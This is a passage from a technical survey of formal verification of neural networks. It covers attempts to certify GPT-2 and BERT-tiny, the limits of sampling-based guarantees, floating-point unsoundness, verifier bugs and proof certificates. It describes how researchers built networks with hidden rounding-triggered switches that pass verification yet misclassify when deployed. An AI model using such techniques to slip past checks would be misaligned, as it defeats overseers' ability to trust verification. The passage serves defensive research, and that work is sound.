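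For each test sentence, Casadio and colleagues generate variants by changing characters, replacing words, and asking a language model for paraphrases. They compute a vector for each variant and find the smallest box that contains the vectors. Each query is to determine whether the classifier gives the correct label everywhere in the box. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries, but proved only 418 and found counterexamples for the other 662. A counterexample is a point in the box, which may not be the vector of any sentence. A proof covers a new paraphrase only if the paraphrase's vector falls inside the box.

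*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a related method to whole language models, starting just after the step that turns tokens into vectors. It builds a zonotope from the Jacobian, a table of how strongly each output responds to each input. It tests whether BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, assigns the same sentiment to a sentence when the vectors change slightly. It then tests whether GPT-2, with 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, predicts the same next token.

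At a radius of 0.002, the method certified the next token for 40 per cent of the test inputs. These certificates are not sound proofs, because they could still be wrong in ways that random samples and attacks don't detect. An earlier version multiplied its error estimate by 1.5 and certified 54 per cent, but these tests showed that some certificates were wrong. With a multiplier of 2, the tests found no errors in 450 checks on 150 inputs.

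| Networks | Parameters | Property | Allowed change | Sound? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers in VNN-COMP | 68,000 to 76,000 | same label | 1/255 in each pixel value | yes |
| safeNLP classifiers | about 4,000 | correct label | box around the variants of a sentence | yes, without the language model |
| GPT-2 | 124 million | same next token | radius of 0.002 around the token vectors | no |

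The competition's image generators include some larger transformers, but those networks have only five inputs.

A chatbot also produces more than one token. Suppose it always picks the most likely next token. If a verifier proves that the first token is the same for every allowed prompt, that token can be added to every prompt and the verifier can go on to the second. Repeating this could prove that the whole answer stays the same, but only if every step succeeds. If each step succeeded 40 per cent of the time and the steps were independent, the verifier could prove a ten-token answer about once in 10,000 attempts.

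### What should a proof establish?

Word substitution is comparatively easy to specify. If a sentence has 20 words and each has five listed synonyms, the input region consists of 6^20, or about 4 × 10^15, versions of the sentence, and the condition is that the classifier gives them all the same label. People may disagree about whether two words mean the same thing, but once they settle on a list, a computer can check whether any sentence belongs to the region.

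Honesty and harmlessness have no such definition. Whether an answer is honest depends on what is true and perhaps on what the model has represented internally, and neither is a simple function of the output scores. Whether it is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so the same chemical instructions may be suitable for a laboratory course and dangerous elsewhere. The input region is also unclear, because people want a model to behave well on every prompt, including kinds nobody has thought of.

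One substitute is to train a second network to judge answers and prove that the first never produces an answer that the second rejects. This turns the question into a query about numbers, but the judge can be wrong, and the proof would also cover any answers it misjudges. The verifier would also have to bound both networks together.

The properties in the competition are much simpler. Besides robustness, they include limits on prediction error, rules that an output must rise when an input rises, and safety conditions for controllers. VNN-LIB 2.0, a new language for writing such properties, can also express nonlinear conditions and relations between several networks. But the properties still describe numerical inputs and outputs, so someone has to express a concept like harm in those terms.

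### Weaker guarantees that scale better

Some methods make statements about random inputs instead of the worst case. PT-LiRPA, for example, combines linear bound propagation with hidden-layer ranges estimated from samples. The statistics behind such estimates do not depend on the size of the network. For any single neuron, running the network on 3,000 random inputs is enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.9 per cent of the input region gives a value no larger than the largest one observed.

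The remaining 0.1 per cent may include the inputs an attacker would choose. Suppose a neuron adds up 3,072 inputs, each between −1 and 1. For random inputs, the standard deviation of the sum is 32, and the largest of a million random sums is usually around 155. The sampled range may be accurate for random noise, but an attacker can reach the true maximum of 3,072, about 20 times as large, by setting every input to 1.

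Such errors also occur in practice. SobolBox, a competition tool, samples a network and searches for its extreme outputs. Its developer describes its "proved" answers as high-confidence but unsound. On safeNLP in 2025, the organisers credited SobolBox with proving 795 of the 1,080 queries. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 647 queries, so at most 433 could hold. At least 362 of SobolBox's claimed proofs therefore contradict a counterexample, even though these networks have only 30 inputs.

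Conformal methods also use samples. A program measures its prediction errors on test cases and chooses a margin large enough to cover most of them. If the next case comes from the same source, the margin will cover its error with a known probability. The competition tools NNV and n2v include this option, and NNV's developers say it scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees. An attacker does not draw inputs from the same source, so the probability does not apply to attacks.

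In the 2025 competition, NNV claimed proofs for 190 of 200 queries about photographs in 100 classes, while α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 29, so the two tools disagreed on at least 19 queries. The organisers counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong when they allowed a rounding error of one millionth in the counterexamples. Kaulen and colleagues do not say whether NNV used its conformal method on this benchmark.

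Randomised smoothing gives a stronger guarantee, but for a different classifier. It adds normally distributed noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the top label appears with probability p, which is more than one half. Then no change with Euclidean length below

σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the most common label, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. This holds because moving the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the label's probability cannot fall below one half until the shift is large enough.

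With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed radius is 0.58. The guarantee covers every change within that radius, including attacks. The program estimates p from samples, so a certificate has a small chance of being wrong, but more samples can make this chance as small as one likes. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size and with any kind of layer.

The main drawback of randomized smoothing is that it gives no guarantee for the network without noise. It also takes many passes per image, and the noise can lower accuracy. The radius is often too small to cover changes that are limited separately in each pixel value. If each of 3,072 values can change by 8/255, the total change can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, three times the radius in the example. At 2/255, the length is at most 0.43, which is within the radius.

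### Will verification reach large models?

Some researchers treat size largely as an engineering problem. Vorobyov and Ilyushin aim to remove the memory limit by using more processors. The NeuralSAT team has proposed ZonoGPT, which it describes as a step towards verifying large GPT models. Ladner and colleagues take the quick adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 as a sign that the field is ready for more complex properties.

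Verification software has also become much easier to write. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak used Claude Code, an AI coding tool, to build Vibecheck in two months. It implements known methods and scored within 3 per cent of α,β-CROWN. But both tools had the same difficulty with the vision transformers, where Vibecheck proved 111 queries and α,β-CROWN proved 123.

Others try to verify something smaller, such as the individual circuits in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*. Casadio and colleagues suggest using small verified classifiers to screen the inputs of larger language systems. Current verifiers can handle such a filter, but the guarantee covers only the filter's label, not the larger system's answer.

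More processors and better software can extend the current methods to somewhat larger networks, and the rise from 64.5 to 80 per cent on photographs in 100 classes suggests that further progress is possible. For large language models, researchers would also have to write down a property worth proving, and then either find much tighter bounds on attention and normalisation or design models that are easy to bound.

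## Does the proved bound hold for the network as it runs?

The proofs described so far treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer runs the network in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of most operations. A bound that is correct for the function can therefore be wrong for the running program. The verifier is also a program, with its own rounding errors and bugs.

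### Rounding and the order of additions

Single precision, the 32-bit format, has 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but the next is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives a result halfway between the two, which the usual rounding rule rounds back to 16,777,216. The order of a calculation can therefore change its result, since adding 1 twice leaves 16,777,216 unchanged, while adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

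| Calculation | Single precision | Double precision |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

Double precision, the 64-bit format, has the same problem from 2^53 upwards.

A neuron in a real network may add up thousands of products. The order of these additions depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs the program handles at once. On parallel hardware, it can also vary from one run to the next.

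The example network is too small to have this problem, because each of its sums has only two terms. Its bound y ≤ 2 also holds when results are rounded to the nearest single-precision number. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so y is largest at x1 = 1. There, the rounding errors of the two neurons add up to less than half the distance from 2 to the next single-precision number, so the final sum rounds to at most 2. An argument this short rarely works for larger networks.

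Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness in *No Soundness in the Real World*. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds cover the exact function, and practically sound if they cover every output the deployed program can produce.

### Networks that pass verification and then misbehave

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked small image classifiers that they had trained for robustness. They looked for images that MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming, certified as robust even though the network, when run, gave a different label to an allowed variation of the image.

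They started with a certified image and darkened it until MIPVerify only just certified it. They then used MIPVerify to find the allowed variation that gave the correct class the smallest lead. Finally, they made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to the pixel values and kept those that reduced the lead in the running program, until rounding errors changed the label.

Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 digits and 32 small photographs, using five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast algorithm with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes. They had moved the images to the edge of what MIPVerify could certify, so the result does not show how often ordinary certificates fail. CROWN's looser bounds gave some protection here, since CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones.

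That protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a classifier with two scores, the output u of a ReLU and the constant 0.0000001. They chose the ReLU's bias so that its pre-activation never exceeds zero on the input region. In exact arithmetic, u is then always 0, and CROWN proved that the network always picks the second class. In the running program, rounding errors raised u above the constant for some inputs and changed the label. This worked with all five ways of computing convolutions. An attacker could add layers that multiply both scores by ten million to make the scores look ordinary.

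Szász and colleagues hid a switch in a digit classifier. One neuron receives the same inputs whatever the image, and computes a sum like those in the table above. If the result matches the one produced by a particular number format or order of additions, the network gives wrong answers. One version labelled 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, run in PyTorch on a graphics processor, labelled 98.11 per cent correctly when it received ten images at a time but only 0.11 per cent when it received one.

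They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would have certified none of them.

| What triggers the switch | Where the network misbehaved | Configurations that certified images |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | one of two formats | 10 of 10 |
| Order of additions, easy to detect | 5 of 8 settings | 0 of 10 |
| Order of additions, harder | 1 of 8 settings | 6 of 10 |
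| Order of additions, hardest | none of 8 settings | 10 of 10 |

The first row is the most worrying because every configuration certified images on a network that fails in a common number format. The last row matters less because none of the tested settings triggered that switch. These experiments give no evidence that ordinary training produces such switches. The risk is greatest when someone relies on a verifier to approve a network from an untrusted supplier.

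### Rounding the bounds outwards

With directed rounding, the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In the table's first calculation, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives the interval [16,777,216, 16,777,218]. Subtracting 16,777,216 leaves [0, 2], which contains both the exact answer, 1, and the computer's answer, 0.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds for a sum always contain the computed result if the verifier uses the same number format and order of additions as the deployed program. If the order differs, the result may fall outside the bounds. For example, if the verifier computes 1 + 1 + 16,777,216 from left to right, both steps are exact, so its interval is the single number 16,777,218. A program that starts with the large number loses each 1 to rounding and returns 16,777,216, which is outside the interval.

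A verifier could instead compute the lower bound with the order of addition that gives the smallest result. But Szász and colleagues suspect that finding this order is NP-hard, and they show that adding the numbers from largest to smallest does not always give the smallest result.

DeepZ and DeepPoly both claim floating-point soundness. They cover the exact function despite their own rounding errors, but in the tests above both certified images on the first and last networks. PyRAT, which was not tested, claims the same soundness, according to the 2026 competition report by Ladner and colleagues. Its claim applies only to ordinary processors, but PyRAT uses graphics processors for large networks.

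Directed rounding makes the bounds slightly looser. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 terms and the running total stays below 1,024. Single-precision numbers just below 1,024 are about 0.00006 apart, so rounding outwards 1,000 times moves each end of the interval by at most about 0.06. In double precision, each end moves by at most about 0.0000000001, but each number takes twice as much memory.

The larger drawback is that the proof applies only to particular software and hardware. Jia and Rinard warn that switching to Winograd convolution or to a chip with lower precision can invalidate it. They also reject the simpler idea of verifying a slightly larger ε than necessary, because an attacker can design a network that magnifies rounding errors.

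Another option is to avoid rounding differences. If all weights and neuron values are multiples of fixed step sizes, and the steps are large compared with the possible computing error, the program can round each result back to the exact multiple. The verifier and the program then agree regardless of the order of additions. This requires a specially trained network, and when Jia and Rinard wrote, robust training had been studied much less for such networks than for ordinary ones.

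Rounding also makes it harder to judge a verifier's answers. In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran every claimed counterexample in one fixed software environment. They awarded the tool its points even if the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, provided the input lay in the allowed region. But they did not use such a counterexample to penalise another tool that had answered "proved", since its proof about the exact function might still be correct.

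### Finding bugs in verifiers

Ordinary programming errors can also produce false proofs. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported every query about a set of vision transformers as proved. No other tool found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver that Marabou used.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors. They trained 26 small networks with 10 to 75 inputs and planted 206 counterexamples that standard attacks do not find. A verifier that reports any query with a planted counterexample as proved is wrong.

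To plant a counterexample, they choose a random point near the edge of the input region and give it a wrong label. One part of the training loss makes the wrong class score highest at this point, but only by a small margin, since a large one would make the point easier to find. The other part trains the network to resist attacks everywhere else. It reuses attacks from the last 300 passes through the training data, because training only on the newest attacks tends to undo resistance to older ones. They then discard any counterexample that much stronger attacks can find. They also include 260 queries without planted counterexamples, so a developer cannot assume that every query is false.

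The benchmark exposed a bug in auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds for the verifiers α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. An average pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average. The library computed bounds as if the distance between neighbouring windows always equalled their width, so its bounds were wrong when the two differed. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, both verifiers wrongly reported all nine queries as proved when they split on neurons. Comparing the two tools would not have revealed the bug, because they shared the faulty code. The developers have since fixed it.

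The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 queries about a tanh network and two vision transformers. The cause is still unknown, though Marabou's developers suspect the connection to the external solver. The benchmark found no errors in PyRAT or in the 2024 version of Marabou, which does not support vision transformers.

Passing the test is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound. Zhou, Shen and colleagues added errors to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the networks. They had to shrink the input region and the hidden-layer bounds by 26 to 50 per cent before either tool made a false claim. A smaller error can go unnoticed because the bounds are often too loose to prove anything even after they shrink.

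Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition used a version of the benchmark in which every query has a counterexample. A tool that never answers "proved" would pass that version. Another competition benchmark, SAT ReLU, includes true and false queries with known answers. It converts 50 solvable and 50 unsolvable 3SAT problems into networks, much as the hardness proof for verification does.

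In the 2026 competition, the organisers counted one wrong answer or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 94 for NeuralSAT and 955 for Agate, a new tool. These totals don't show how many proofs were false. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

### Certificates and small checkers

A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. A verifier can make its proofs checkable too, by producing a certificate that a separate, much simpler program tests. Users then need to trust only this checker, not the whole verifier.

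*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced such certificates for Marabou. A certificate is a tree with a branch for every case split, and each final case comes with a short calculation that rules out a counterexample. For the query y ≤ 2 on the example network, three final cases are enough. In the case where both neurons are active, a counterexample would have to satisfy y > 2 as well as

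y = z1 + z2,
z1 + z2 = 2·x1,
x1 ≤ 1.

Adding the first line, the second line and twice the third gives y ≤ 2, a contradiction. The certificate for this case needs only the multipliers 1, 1 and 2. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. The checker follows the tree and does the arithmetic. If a calculation fails, the user receives a warning.

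The tree can be exponentially large, like the search that produced it. A way to write short certificates for all true queries would prove that NP = coNP, which is a major open problem.

The checker can also contain errors. Marabou's original checker is written in C++, and Desmartin, Isac and colleagues note in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) that this raises doubts about its floating-point precision. They rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved mathematical results that the checking algorithm relies on. An earlier Imandra version, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), replaced floating-point numbers with numbers of unlimited precision, which made checking slower.

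*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes keeping certificates small by proving the property on a smaller network. The certificate then combines a proof that the smaller network's possible outputs include all outputs of the original with a proof that the smaller network has the property.

Their method removes neurons with similar bounds and adds an interval to the next layer to cover whatever they could have contributed. Removing the second hidden neuron of the example network gives

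y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + [0, 2],

which includes every true output but allows values up to 4. The smaller network therefore cannot prove y ≤ 2.5, and the program would have to restore the neuron. To save time, it generates a certificate only after an ordinary verifier has succeeded on the smaller network. Elboher and colleagues leave the evaluation to future work, so they do not show how much smaller the certificates become.

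The competition organisers want to eventually require certificates for proved queries. But a certificate about the exact function doesn't show that the deployed program computes that function accurately enough.

### Correct code and good behaviour

We can guarantee a property of a running network by showing that the code computes the network's function to within a known error δ, and that the function has the property with enough margin to absorb that error. If the exact function satisfies y ≤ 2 and every computed output is within 0.001 of the exact one, the program satisfies y ≤ 2.001. A classifier keeps its label if its highest exact score exceeds every other by more than 2δ.

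Neither claim implies the other. Correct code for a badly trained network reproduces all of the network's mistakes. Conversely, the digit classifier that fails in 32-bit arithmetic would label most images correctly if the program computed its function exactly.

Limiting δ can be difficult because rounding errors in early layers pass through all later ones. Their worst-case total can grow exponentially with depth, as it can for the errors from simplified blocks, although the real error is probably far smaller.

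*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) expresses both claims in Lean, a programming language whose small core checks mathematical proofs. It represents a network as a graph of precisely defined operations. The same graph can compute with real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals, so a proof and a program can refer to the same object.

| Part of TorchLean | Status |
|---|---|
| Interval bounds for supported operations | proved in Lean |
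| Gradients for supported graphs, under stated conditions | proved in Lean |
| Basic 32-bit arithmetic, modelled as an exact result followed by rounding | proved in Lean for finite results |
| CROWN certificates from other tools | checked by repeating the bound calculations |
| Programs for graphics processors | tested or assumed correct |
| Lean's fast built-in floating-point arithmetic | tested or assumed correct |

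TorchLean does not prove that a network runs correctly on a graphics processor. Its own verifier is weaker than specialised tools. On 30 queries about digit classifiers, it proved 6, while an external version of α-CROWN reported proving 13. Those 13 would count as checked results only after TorchLean had repeated the calculations. Even the 6 depend on Lean's fast built-in arithmetic, which Lean's core cannot check.

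The more explicit model of 32-bit arithmetic is very slow. In one stage of training a controller, the search for counterexamples took 1,212 seconds with that model and about 0.015 seconds in Python, a factor of roughly 80,000.

TorchLean's precise definitions can also reveal mistakes unrelated to rounding. For example, a language model should normally predict each word only from earlier words, and a programming error can let it use later ones. A verifier could still produce a valid certificate for the faulty program, but the certificate would be about a function the developers did not intend. George and colleagues make the rule about earlier words part of the operation's definition, so a program that breaks the rule no longer matches the definition.
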